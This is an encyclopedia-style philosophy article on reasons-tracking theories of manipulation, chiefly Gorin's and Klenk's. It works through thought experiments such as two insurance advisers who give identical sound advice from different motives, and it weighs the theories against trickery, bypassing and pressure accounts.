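# Reasons-tracking accounts of manipulation

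## What is a reasons-tracking account of manipulation?

Reasons-tracking accounts are theories in moral philosophy about what it is to manipulate another person. Their defenders hold that an influence is manipulative when it does not depend on whether the person being influenced has good reason to believe, feel or do what the influencer wants. The philosophers Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk developed the two main versions.

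Tom is a self-employed roofer with two children, no sick pay and savings that would last about six weeks. He asks a financial adviser, Anna, whether he should do something about this. Anna tells him that a broken leg could keep him off roofs for months, that a certain insurance policy would replace most of his income after the fourth week, and that he can afford the premium. All of this is true and the argument is sound. Tom thinks it over and buys the policy. In a second version of the case, Tom asks Anna's colleague Bruno, who earns the same commission and says the same words, and Tom again thinks it over and buys. If Tom had already had similar cover through a trade association, however, Anna would not have mentioned the policy, whereas Bruno would still have recommended it, using whatever pitch seemed most likely to work.

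On a reasons-tracking account, Bruno manipulates Tom and Anna does not.

This verdict is surprising because a film of the two meetings would show no difference between them. But lying has the same feature. A false sentence can be a lie from one speaker and an honest mistake from another, and a recording would not show which it was. The difference also matters to Tom in practice, because he can check only some of what an adviser tells him and also relies on the fact that the adviser raised the policy at all. That fact is evidence that the policy suits him if the adviser is Anna, but very little evidence if it is Bruno, who would have raised it with anybody. If Tom overheard Bruno explaining how he works, Tom would have good reason to check the paperwork for anything Bruno left out, even though Bruno left out nothing this time.

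Some people will still feel that Bruno is a bad adviser who happened not to manipulate anyone this time. A defender of the account has to give them an argument, which starts from what a theory of manipulation is for.

### Two questions to keep apart

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the identification question (which influences are manipulative, and what they have in common) from the evaluation question (when and why manipulation is wrong).

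A theory of manipulation has to distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call this the demarcation problem. Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is too broad, because it would include dressing up for a job interview. A smart suit worn on one day is poor evidence of what the wearer is like on other days, so it hardly counts as rational persuasion, and it threatens nobody. Jongepier and Klenk add that philosophers do not understand persuasion and coercion well enough to define manipulation as whatever is left over.

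Reasons-tracking accounts seem to separate manipulation from coercion less clearly than from persuasion. Jongepier and Klenk conclude that coercers care about reasons in a way that manipulators do not. This has some merit, since a robber with a knife gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over the wallet, and his plan depends on the victim seeing it. But the robber cares only about a reason that he has created himself. Someone who threatens to end a friendship unless she gets her way does much the same, and most people would call her a manipulator.

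The philosopher Allen Wood argues against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, which would be a shortcut to answering the evaluation question. If someone asks what is wrong with a social media platform, "it is manipulative" sounds like an explanation. If "manipulative" already meant "influences people wrongly", that answer would only repeat the complaint. Most people would also describe some cases as justified manipulation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Perhaps the manipulation still counts against what he does but is outweighed by the lives he saves (philosophers call such a wrong "pro tanto"). Or perhaps manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and the presumption lapses in this case. On either view, showing that Bruno manipulated Tom does not yet establish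 how badly Bruno behaved.

The advisers are a useful test because several of the usual explanations of why manipulation is wrong do not apply to them. Bruno did Tom no harm, since Tom is better off with the policy. It is hard to say that he damaged Tom's autonomy, because Tom made up his own mind on accurate information. Claudia Mills comes closer in a 1995 essay on manipulation in politics, where she wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Bruno treats Tom's thin savings as such a lever. Whether this is a serious wrong or only an unattractive attitude is a separate dispute. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only where it infringes some independent right, and it is not obvious which of Tom's rights Bruno infringed, unless customers have a right to sincere advice. Someone could agree with Gibert about when manipulation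 is wrong and still accept that Bruno manipulates Tom.

### Whose reasons, and where they come in

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing, feeling or doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves someone, whether or not it counts in favour of what they do. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, takes this distinction from Derek Parfit. Tom's six weeks of savings are a normative reason for him to buy the policy, and would be even if he never looked at his bank balance. In the story, they are also his motivating reason. If he instead bought the policy because Anna reminded him of his sister, the resemblance would be his motivating reason but would not count in favour of buying it.

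Anna and Bruno have reasons of their own, but an influence has to track the target's reasons. Bruno's commission, for example, is a good reason for him to want the sale but doesn't give Tom a reason to buy. Tom's normative reason is among Anna's motivating reasons, since she recommends the policy partly because he needs it. Bruno at most uses Tom's need to help make the sale.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any theory of this type is hard to assess until it specifies which of the many kinds of reason matters. Suppose an uncle has died and left Tom a fortune, but nobody in the room knows it yet. The facts no longer support the policy, although everything Tom and Anna know still does, so it is unclear whether Anna's advice tracks his reasons. A similar question comes up when what is good for someone differs from what they morally ought to do. The objection is fair, but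 it only has force where the different kinds of reason conflict, and in Tom's original story they agree.

An influence can also fail to track reasons at more than one point. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* distinguishes the influencer's motivations, the means the influencer chooses and the resulting state of the target, here called the aim, the method and the response. Anna's aim is for Tom to have the cover he needs, while Bruno's is to make the sale. Both use the same method, a sound argument, and get the same response, a sensible decision by Tom. The fault lies in Bruno's aim and his grounds for choosing that method.

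Small changes to the story change which part fails to track Tom's reasons. If Anna is convinced Tom needs the policy but invents a deadline because she worries he will dither, her aim tracks his reasons but her method does not, because a fake deadline would hurry him just as well into a policy he had no use for. If Anna argues honestly and Tom buys because of the resemblance to his sister, only his response fails to track his reasons, and hardly anyone would call Anna a manipulator. Theorists disagree about which of these failures makes an influence manipulative. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* places the fault in the choice of method, arguing that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the target.

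### What "tracking" means

Gorin briefly defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a later paper of his. The definition depends mostly on what "track" means, and Gorin concedes in the draft that he has no general account of what makes a process reasons-tracking.

A wall thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives a correct reading when the room happens to be at 20 degrees. Comparing its reading with a working thermometer's would not tell them apart, but heating the room would, because only the working thermometer's needle would move. The working thermometer tracks the temperature, meaning that its reading depends on the temperature and would have been different if the temperature had been. Bruno is like the stuck thermometer, because his recommendation is correct for Tom but would have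 been the same for a customer with no use for the policy.

Robert Nozick made tracking famous as a theory of knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). The problem he faced was that a belief can be true by luck. A woman glances at a stopped clock that shows noon, and it is in fact noon. Her belief is true, but she does not know the time. Nozick added two conditions to true belief, where S is a person and p is what the person believes:

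- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
- If p were true, S would believe that p.

The woman fails the first of these, because at ten to twelve the clock would still have shown noon and she would still have believed it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the condition concerns only close possible worlds, meaning situations where p is false but which are otherwise much like the actual one. Philosophers now call this condition "sensitivity", and Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, trace earlier forms of it to Fred Dretske in 1971 and Alvin Goldman in 1976.

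The condition on knowledge can be adapted to manipulation by replacing the belief with the influence, and the truth of p with the support of the target's reasons. The condition is then that if the target's reasons did not support the outcome, the influencer would not use this influence. Anna meets this condition, but Bruno does not. This is a first approximation, and the exact wording of the conditional matters a good deal. Gorin describes it as a matter of "normative luck" when manipulated people end up doing what they have reason to do, which is a close counterpart of a belief that happens to be true.

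The parallel with Nozick's theory is incomplete in two ways. First, his other condition has no obvious role here. An adviser too shy to mention the policy to people who badly need it would fail that condition, but she would not be manipulating anyone. Second, in Nozick's theory a person's belief tracks a fact, which can be about anything, whereas here one person's conduct has to track what another person has reason to do. A failure can therefore be a failure towards that other person, which is part of why manipulation, unlike a stopped clock, looks like a moral matter.

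The other source is the literature on moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation, is their own and responds to reasons. Roughly, a mechanism responds to reasons if a person acting from it would recognise good reasons to act otherwise across a suitable range of cases, and would act on such reasons in at least some of them. A shoplifter who would put the scarf back if they noticed a store detective acts from a mechanism of this kind, while someone whose compulsion would make them steal it anyway does not.

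Fischer and Ravizza spoke of mechanisms because of a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black can take control of Jones's brain and will do so if Jones is about to choose in a way Black dislikes, but Jones chooses what Black wants without any help. With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, yet he acted on his own deliberation, which was working normally. We therefore need to examine the process that actually produced his choice and how it would have behaved if the reasons had been different. In Anna's case, we ask whether the concern that produced her advice would also have produced it for a customer who didn't need the policy. This usually, but not always, gives the same answer as simply asking what she would have done.

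### What the idea adds to older theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most other accounts into roughly three groups. On bypassing theories, manipulators bypass the target's reasoning, as subliminal adverts would if they worked the way people imagine. On trickery theories, manipulators lead the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. The standard example is Iago's treatment of Othello. On pressure theories, manipulators make refusing unpleasant, for instance by nagging or sulking, but stop short of coercion.

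It is hard to fault Bruno on any of these grounds. Tom reasoned well, he believes nothing false about the policy, and nobody pressured him. So the tracking idea makes it possible to find fault with an influence that leaves the target's reasoning, information and options intact. It may also explain what very different tactics have in common, since a subliminal advert, Iago's insinuations and a week of nagging could all work on someone with no good reason to go along.

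A trickery theorist can reply that Tom does have one false belief, namely that Bruno recommended the policy because it suits him. We can test this by changing the case so that Bruno first announces that he recommends the policy to everyone who walks in, then gives the same sound argument. Tom is no longer mistaken about Bruno, who still cares as little about Tom's reasons as before. Many people will be less inclined to call this manipulation, which suggests that the hidden motive was at least part of what made the original case seem manipulative. Defenders of tracking can respond that openness doesn't generally stop an influence from being manipulative, since the targets of nagging and guilt trips usually know exactly what is going on. But nagging is a poor way to move someone even when the nagger is right, whereas Bruno's argument is a good one, so it's not clear that the comparison applies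 to him.

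## How can someone manipulate with true claims and good arguments?

Bruno resembles several characters Gorin invented in his 2014 article to attack what was then the standard view of manipulation. On that view, a manipulator must either bypass the target's rational capacities, so that they play no part in what the target does, or subvert them, so that they play a part but go wrong. Gorin uses "rational capacities" to mean roughly the abilities to reason logically, weigh options against one's own values, adjust to new information and act on the result. If the standard view were right, nobody could manipulate with a sound argument, since a sound argument engages these abilities without disturbing them.

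Gorin suspects that people hold the view partly because they think of manipulation as bad and rational persuasion as good, and conclude that no influence can be both. That doesn't follow, since a normally friendly act, such as giving someone a bottle of wine, can also be a bribe.

### What "bypass or subvert" could mean

Gorin starts with a natural meaning of "bypass or subvert", finds a manipulator who doesn't fit it, widens the meaning to include that manipulator, and then looks for another who doesn't fit the wider meaning.

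The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a dean who wants a more industrious colleague and hires psychologists to brainwash her into loving her work. The brainwashing literally bypasses her reasoning. Other manipulation depends on the victim's ability to reason. For example, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists might quote Scripture to win over religious voters. He needs them to notice the quotations, infer that he is one of them and see this as a reason to vote for him.

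Perhaps the candidate subverts the voters' reasoning instead. On one reading, that means putting people in a state of mind where they can't reason properly, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill that is really meant to enrich their friends. Gorin's counterexample is a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides against it. The doctor exploits a bias she already had, which psychologists call the framing effect, without causing any panic or confusion.

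So perhaps subverting people's rational capacities means preventing those capacities from serving their purpose, no matter who created the obstacle. If their purpose is to help people get what they want, given their own beliefs and values, this covers the doctor, whose patient wanted every chance of a longer life but gave one up because of how the doctor worded a statistic. But it doesn't cover James, who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes in God, and also believes that he would have no reason to go on living if there were no God. James finds the best arguments for atheism and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James manipulated Jacques, even though Jacques reasoned well by the standards of his own beliefs and values.

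A defender of the standard view can say that Jacques was wrong to think a godless life not worth living. On this reading of the view, the widest Gorin considers, the rational capacities are meant to lead people to what they really have reason to do, and James exploited a mistake that prevented this. To refute it, Gorin needs a case in which a manipulated person does what she really has reason to do, and does it for that reason.

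Gorin offers two cases. In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and worries that you won't believe it. Until then, he gives you sensible advice, argues soundly, makes true claims that you can easily check and criticises other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, so he never tells the lie. In the other case, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She knows she can't win by campaigning mainly on it, so she finds out from pollsters what voters want on everything else, adopts those policies and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that the policies are also the right ones.

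The liar's departure matters because, if he had stayed and told the lie, a defender of the standard view could say that your trust was a mistake that was about to harm you. Since he leaves, your trust does you no harm, and Gorin holds that you had good reason for it throughout. Gorin still thinks that if you found the man's journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you with his good advice.

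Trust Me is the more convincing of the two. Many people think that a candidate who adopts the policies voters want is doing what a candidate in a democracy should do. They might instead object to Green playing down the one thing she is determined to do, which most of her voters oppose, and that looks more like ordinary deception about her priorities.

### Good reasons as levers

Gorin also uses these cases to correct Claudia Mills, who held that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones and noted that a bad reason can work as well as a good one as a causal lever. Gorin replies that a good reason can also work as well as a bad one. If manipulators care only about what works, they will use a good reason whenever it works better, and then they aren't passing off a bad reason as a good one. Bruno, for example, can tell Tom the truth, while someone selling a useless policy has to invent reasons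 for buying it.

Gorin therefore keeps Mills's claim about how manipulators judge reasons and drops her claim about the quality of the reasons they give. The two claims are easy to confuse because manipulators so often want people to do things that those people have no good reason to do. In those cases manipulators can't make an honest case for the outcome, so they have to use something else. That doesn't mean that they would refuse to use a sound argument if one were available.

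These arguments show what manipulation is not, and the article leaves the positive account to a companion chapter, "Towards a Theory of Interpersonal Manipulation". In a 2018 chapter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gorin adds to his definition that failing to track reasons "need not entail the bypassing or subversion of the targeted agent's rationality". His 2012 working draft contains further cases, a classification and a moral principle, but it is an unfinished conference paper, so these are better read as an early stage of the theory than as his settled position.

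### Neither deceit nor harm

In one of the draft's cases, Carlos tells his boss Lucinda at a party that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, but he says it because he has just had a poor performance review and wants her to like him. He would have said the same if he had thought the reorganisation a disaster. Carlos has not lied, and Lucinda is wrong only about why he is praising her work.

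The draft presents Carlos's case as a subtle form of deception, since his plan would probably fail if Lucinda knew what he was doing, so the case doesn't show that manipulation can occur without deception. The counterexample to the view that manipulation requires deception is a different case, in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of drunkenness and makes no secret of what he is trying to do. Although she knows his aim all along, she starts drinking again after a particularly stressful event, misses work and loses the promotion.

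Not everyone would call this manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, lists Gorin, Klenk, Anne Barnhill and Robert Noggle among those who think people can manipulate openly. He contrasts them with Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who would reclassify open influence as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. The rival at work is hard to place in either category, because he makes no threats and, although he praises the drink, his plan depends on her craving it rather than on her finding his praise convincing.

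Harm is easier to rule out, since manipulation can benefit the person manipulated. Suppose an elderly woman with dementia has an infection and refuses to go to hospital. She would go if her late husband asked her to, and she sometimes mistakes her son for him. Her son waits until she makes this mistake, then asks her to go, speaking as his father. He has manipulated her and very likely done her good. The published article has a similar case, in which a doctor uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits the patient's considered judgement.

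On Gorin's view, none of these people's influence tracks the target's reasons. Carlos would have praised even a disaster, the rival wants his colleague to relapse, which the colleague has every reason to avoid, and the son's impersonation could have sent his mother somewhere she had no reason to go. Gorin also thinks this explains why deceit and harm often accompany manipulation. Someone who wants an outcome that reasons don't support will often have to mislead people to get it, and those people will often be worse off afterwards.

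But ruling out the alternatives doesn't show that the tracking account is right, because manipulation may have no single defining feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think that cases of manipulation resemble one another in various ways without all sharing one feature. They could accept all of Gorin's counterexamples. His case for tracking therefore depends on how well the idea distinguishes manipulation from other influence in examples that nobody designed for it.

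### Normative luck

Gorin calls it "normative luck" when manipulated people act as they have reason to, but this kind of luck can be common. Suppose 95 out of every 100 self-employed roofers need the policy that Bruno sells. His recommendation will then be right for nearly all of the roofers he meets. If it is right for Tom, that is still luck in Gorin's sense, because Tom's need for the policy is no part of why Bruno recommends it.

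Gorin contrasts the manipulator with someone who is trying to persuade another person rationally and realizes partway through that her argument is unsound. She will typically stop, even if the listener hasn't noticed the mistake, because she wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. If Anna saw a clause excluding falls from roofs while explaining the policy to Tom, she would point it out even if he was about to sign. Bruno would say nothing, because his pitch was still working.

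The contrast is good, but stopping doesn't prove that someone isn't a manipulator. The man in Trust Me would stop too, since you might catch the mistake later and trust him less. He cares whether you reason well only because it affects your trust. Gorin points out that the man would have no further motive to give you good advice if he learned that you were gullible enough to believe the lie anyway, or too suspicious ever to believe it.

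### Three ways to fail

The draft sorts manipulation into three types, according to what the manipulator believes about the target's reasons and whether those reasons motivate him.

Manipulation is *unreasonable* when the manipulator doesn't believe that the target has good reason to do what the manipulator wants. It is *non-paternalistic reasonable* manipulation when he believes that the target does have good reason, but this either doesn't motivate him or matters to him only as a means to something else. It is *paternalistic* when the target's reasons do motivate him, but he chooses his method purely because it will work, and the method is unrelated to those reasons.

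| Type | Example | Does the aim track reasons? | Does the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable | The rival who tempts a recovering alcoholic | No | Usually not |
| Non-paternalistic reasonable | Bruno; the man in Trust Me | No | It can, as when the argument is sound |
| Paternalistic | The son who poses as his father | Yes | No |

The entry is "usually not" because of the case of James, who gave his cousin Jacques the best available arguments for atheism. These arguments were real reasons to doubt that God exists, but they didn't justify what James hoped Jacques would do.

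The son's case shows why Gorin needs to consider both aim and method. Like Anna, he has the right aim, since he would give up the plan if a nurse told him that the infection was harmless, even if he was sure the plan would work. But posing as his father doesn't show his mother why she should go to hospital, and he chose to do it because explanations had failed. Defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, such as putting fruit at eye level) often say that they act for people's own good. On Gorin's view, that would show that they don't have the wrong aim, but it wouldn't settle whether they are manipulating people.

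*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey 2023) considers someone who tries to persuade another person of a thesis that she thinks is true and well supported, and who deliberately leaves out a piece of accurate evidence because she fears it would mislead him. For example, a doctor who knows that a vaccine is safe might not mention a true but alarming statistic. Everything she says is true, as in Trust Me, but her aim is the reverse of the liar's, because she wants her patient to believe something only because it is well supported. This looks like paternalistic manipulation, but Gorin's definition fits her less well than it fits the son, because her method is connected to the reasons, in that she leaves out whatever she thinks would lead the patient away from them.

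Carlos is also hard to classify, because the answer depends on which outcome he is after. Lucinda has good reason to think that her reorganisation was brilliant, but she thought so before he spoke. He wants her goodwill despite her serious doubts about his work, and one compliment at a party does little to justify that. The man in Trust Me similarly offers sound advice to gain trust that he means to abuse. In both cases, the target has good reason to accept what the influencer says, but may not have good reason to give him what he wants.

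### From a flat ban to a pro tanto wrong

Gorin then asks what is wrong with manipulation. The draft begins with a flat prohibition on intentionally influencing another person through a process that fails to track reasons, then presents three further versions.

The flat version would forbid tricking a severely drunk man into handing over the gun he is waving. Tricking him doesn't seem wrong at all, and reasoning with him would be pointless. Gorin therefore adds an exception for people who are unresponsive to reasons in the relevant way.

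That exception is too broad. A doctor could use it to steer a cognitively impaired patient into an extremely risky procedure with hardly any benefit, on the ground that the patient can't follow reasons anyway. So Gorin also requires that the target have good reason for the outcome. The drunk man's case meets this requirement because he has good reason to give up the gun, but the patient's does not, since he or she has no good reason to undergo the procedure.

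Two cases about borrowing money lead to the last change. In the first, you have good reason to lend to a friend but are severely depressed today and can't respond to reasons. The friend could exploit some compulsion of yours now, or wait until tomorrow and simply ask. Gorin thinks the friend should wait, so the exception should cover only people who are "decisively" unresponsive. In the second, you can respond to reasons and would gladly lend the money, but your friend needs it within minutes and has no time to explain. Manipulating you may then be permissible on balance. In the final version, manipulation is therefore pro tanto wrong unless the target is decisively unresponsive to reasons and has good reason to do what the manipulator wants.

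Gorin also published the core of the exception in a note to his 2014 article, where he denies that manipulation is always wrong, even pro tanto. His example is the doctor who helps the depressed patient, and his two grounds are again that the patient isn't sufficiently responsive to reasons and that good reasons support the choice from the patient's point of view.

The final principle has the same structure as a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Marcia Baron, on which manipulation is sometimes not wrong at all and sometimes wrong but outweighed. The captured terrorist can respond to reasons, so the exception doesn't apply to her. It is therefore still wrong for the interrogator to manipulate her, but the lives saved outweigh that wrong. The result is harder to accept in Bruno's case. His customer Tom can also respond to reasons, so Bruno did something pro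 tanto wrong to Tom, even though he left Tom better off.

The principle has some obvious gaps. Gorin admits that he hasn't said what makes someone decisively unresponsive, and the borrowing case suggests that it depends partly on how long one can wait. More seriously, he also admits that failing to track reasons could distinguish manipulation from persuasion without being what makes manipulation wrong.

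### Does the hidden plan do the work?

A trickery theorist has a simple explanation of Trust Me. The man used sound arguments to make you believe he was honest, and that belief was false because he was planning to lie to you. Without the secret plan, he would just be a friend who gave you good advice for two months.

Noggle's early version of the trickery account makes the point more exactly. As Werner explains it, someone manipulates you when they intentionally move your attitudes further from what they consider ideal for you. The man in Trust Me presumably thinks that, ideally, you wouldn't trust somebody who is planning to deceive you. By encouraging you to trust him, he moves your attitudes further from that ideal, so Noggle can count him as a manipulator without mentioning tracking. Werner also reports that Gorin has called his own account similar to Noggle's, so the two theories may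 not differ much.

To answer the trickery theorist, Gorin needs a single case with both good arguments and an open plan. The case of the rival who openly tempts his colleague lacks good arguments, and Trust Me has them but the plan is secret. The obvious candidate is the version in which Bruno announces that he recommends the policy to everyone, but it is doubtful that he is manipulating anyone.

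The stronger examples are those in which the target reaches sound conclusions. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Suppose we add that she will keep her promises because she wants to win again. The voters are then right about the policies and right to expect her to carry them out. A trickery theorist would have to explain the manipulation by their false belief that she cares.

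But false beliefs about other people's motives are common, and most have nothing to do with manipulation. Suppose a neighbour gives you excellent advice because she promised your dying father she would look after you, but she lets you think she just enjoys your company. She has deceived you about her motives. Still, she would have withdrawn any advice that turned out to be bad for you, and it would be odd to say that she manipulated you into your good decisions. The politician differs from the neighbour because her concealed motive would have led her to argue just as hard for a bad policy if the voters had wanted it.

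Klenk raises a related objection. If the trickery theorist says the voters' mistake was to let a disingenuous influence move them, then manipulating people comes close to meaning getting them to break a rule against being manipulated. If the broken rule instead applies to the politician, such as a rule requiring honest intentions, the theory is no longer about faulty states in the target. This is a fair criticism of some versions of the trickery account, but not all. A theorist can say that the voters falsely believe the politician cares about the environment, without appealing to any rule about disingenuous influence.

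Gorin's best reply is therefore more modest than his article suggests. A secret may be necessary for manipulating someone with good arguments, but it isn't sufficient. To explain which secrets matter, we seem to need the idea that the influence would have gone ahead even if the target's reasons hadn't supported it. Manipulation in these cases would then depend on both concealment and a failure to track reasons, and Gorin's theory would need a further condition for arguments that it doesn't need for temptation.

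### The lawyer who only wants her fee

A tax lawyer doesn't care what happens to her clients, but she gives them excellent advice because they pay well for it. She cares whether her clients have good reasons to follow her advice only as a means to her fee, which fits Gorin's description of non-paternalistic reasonable manipulation. She therefore seems to count as a manipulator, as do many competent doctors and mechanics. This is hard to believe, since most clients would be delighted to have her as their lawyer.

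Gorin might agree that she manipulates her clients but say that the manipulation hardly matters. His final principle, however, implies that she does each client a pro tanto wrong, because they can respond to reasons, and it's hard to say what any of them could complain about.

A better reply is that her advice depends on her clients' situation. If a client had no use for an offshore company, she would advise against setting one up, because bad advice would lose her the client and perhaps her licence. Her advice can track her clients' reasons even if she doesn't care about them, just as a thermometer tracks the temperature. Bruno differs from her because his commission doesn't depend on whether the policy suits the customer. On this reply, what the influencer recommends has to depend on what the target's reasons support, but the influencer doesn't have to value that support for its own sake.

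This reply conflicts with Gorin's judgment about Trust Me. The man in that case also has an incentive to get things right, because he would lose your trust if he gave bad advice. If an incentive is enough to make the lawyer's advice track reasons, it is enough to make the man's advice track them too, and then his individual pieces of advice are not manipulative. Gorin says that they are, and that a good choice you make because of them is partly a product of manipulation.

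He should probably give up that claim. Suppose that during those two months the man persuaded you to fix your roof. When you find his journal, you have every reason to regret trusting him but no reason to regret fixing the roof. He manipulated you into trusting him, and he wanted that trust whether or not you had good reason to give it. Carlos likewise doesn't change Lucinda's opinion of her own work but tries to win her goodwill. The lawyer, as described, wants her clients to follow her advice, pay her and come back, and she gets them to do so by giving them good reason to. If she began using their confidence in her to stop them from checking padded bills, she would be much more like the man in Trust Me.

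So we have to settle which outcome an influence is meant to produce before asking whether it tracks reasons, because the same conversation can track them for one outcome and not for another. Even then, incentives keep an influence tracking reasons only while the circumstances that maintain them last. The lawyer might recommend a pointless trust fund if she were certain that nobody would find out, and whether this possibility affects whether she is manipulating today's client depends on how we word the counterfactual test. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation, and whose patient needs one, may be in Bruno's position or the lawyer's, depending on whether anything, such as fear of a review board, would have stopped her from recommending the operation to a patient who didn't need it.

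## What must track the reasons: the aim, the method or the target's response?

Gorin looks at both the influencer's aim and the method. Klenk thinks that the method is enough. His article *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) contains a two-part definition of manipulative action. Let M be the influencer, S the target and b the outcome. M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

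- M uses some method m to get S to do, think or feel b; and
- M disregards whether m reveals to S the reasons, if any, that S has for b.

The first part excludes accidents. Someone whose yawn makes everyone in a railway carriage yawn hasn't manipulated them, because she wasn't trying to make them yawn. The second part contains the theory. When Bruno recommends the insurance policy to Tom, he wants the pitch most likely to work. This one happens to show Tom why he needs the policy, but Bruno would have been just as happy with one that didn't. He need not have thought about this consciously.

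According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support, and to do it because they recognise those reasons. The method doesn't have to be an argument. A friend who bursts into tears when you describe how much you drink may show you that you have reason to stop, and may do so better than a list of health risks would.

### Having reasons and seeing them

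Klenk explicitly says that someone who fits the definition may still care whether the target has reasons, and gives parents as an example. Suppose a mother wants her three-year-old to put on a coat because it is freezing outside. She cares that he has a reason to wear it, but he is too young to follow an explanation, so she tells him that explorers always wear coats, or whatever else will get him to put it on. She thought about his reasons when she decided what she wanted him to do, but not when she decided how to get him to do it.

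The cafeteria manager in *Interpersonal Manipulation* is in a similar position. He puts healthy food where he knows pupils will take more of it, such as at eye level. If he learned that the "healthy" yoghurt was mostly sugar, he would move it. But the position of a salad doesn't show pupils why they should eat it, and the same placement would work just as well for doughnuts. On Klenk's view, the manager and the mother both manipulate, although he suspects that what parents do to young children is often permissible.

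Defenders of the manager sometimes point out that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. Jones is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Klenk's definition also distinguishes the manager from a colleague who puts the food out in the order it arrives. The colleague influences what the pupils eat without trying to, so he doesn't manipulate them, even if they end up with the same lunches.

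Klenk considers adding a condition about the outcome, which would bring his theory closer to Gorin's. *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives two arguments against this. First, people who care how they influence others, but not whether the outcome is reasonable for those they influence, don't seem manipulative, whereas people with the opposite priorities do. Second, the condition would demand too much, since only altruistic or mutually beneficial influence would satisfy it. For example, a marketer can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past.

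Gorin could simply disagree about who seems manipulative. A better argument for Klenk's position is that an influencer who insists on revealing reasons will have no method left when there are no reasons to reveal. Suppose a third adviser, Carla, wants her commission as much as Bruno wants his but will only sell a policy by showing the customer why he needs it. If the customer already has similar cover, she has nothing to show him, so she can't sell him the policy. Her aim doesn't track her customers' reasons, but her recommendations still depend on those reasons because of her scruples about method.

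This argument has a gap, because the definition mentions only reasons *for* the outcome, and there is almost always some reason to buy insurance. Carla could tell the customer how well he would sleep with extra cover but hide a clause that excludes his job. The definition, read literally, doesn't apply to her, since she does care whether he sees his reasons to buy. Klenk can reply that "revealing" means helping people do what their reasons support, and hiding the clause doesn't do that. That seems right, but then a theory about method has to consider whether the outcome is reasonable after all.

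### Influence in plain sight

Klenk developed the view partly as an alternative to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's claim that manipulation is always hidden. He objects that, on their account, whether someone manipulates depends on whether the target notices. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking the buyer to imagine how impressed her colleagues will be. If she sees what he is doing, the influence isn't hidden, so on their account he hasn't manipulated her, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a less observant buyer. Klenk also worries that their account makes victims partly responsible for not being more alert and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

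On the indifference view, it doesn't matter whether the buyer notices, because the definition concerns only the salesman's choice of method. The same goes for Zaire, a character in the article who is an online marketer and expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She hadn't planned to have children, and she knows why the adverts are appearing and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. If the advertisers chose these adverts because they sell prams, without regard to whether they show Zaire any reason to have a child, they manipulate her even though she knows why she is seeing them.

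Emotional blackmail is harder for Klenk's account to explain than he suggests. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark is a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Klenk explains the case by saying that Mark chooses whatever works. But like the robber with the knife, Mark needs his victim to see the reason he has given her. If Carola had misheard the threat, he would have repeated it more clearly. So it isn't obvious that Mark disregards whether his method reveals reasons.

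Klenk could say that only reasons Carola already had should count, and that Mark created this one. However, people often create reasons for each other without manipulating them, as when your neighbour offers you £20 to mow her lawn. Klenk would need to explain how Mark's threat differs from her offer, and the definition doesn't distinguish them.

Guilt trips raise a related difficulty. In an example Klenk takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He tells her repeatedly over a weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this makes her feel guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but her parents' fear is presumably some reason for Janice to stay at home, and Mike is drawing her attention to it. The best evidence that he is manipulating her is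 the repetition. Janice understood the first time, so he was probably relying on her guilt when he kept telling her.

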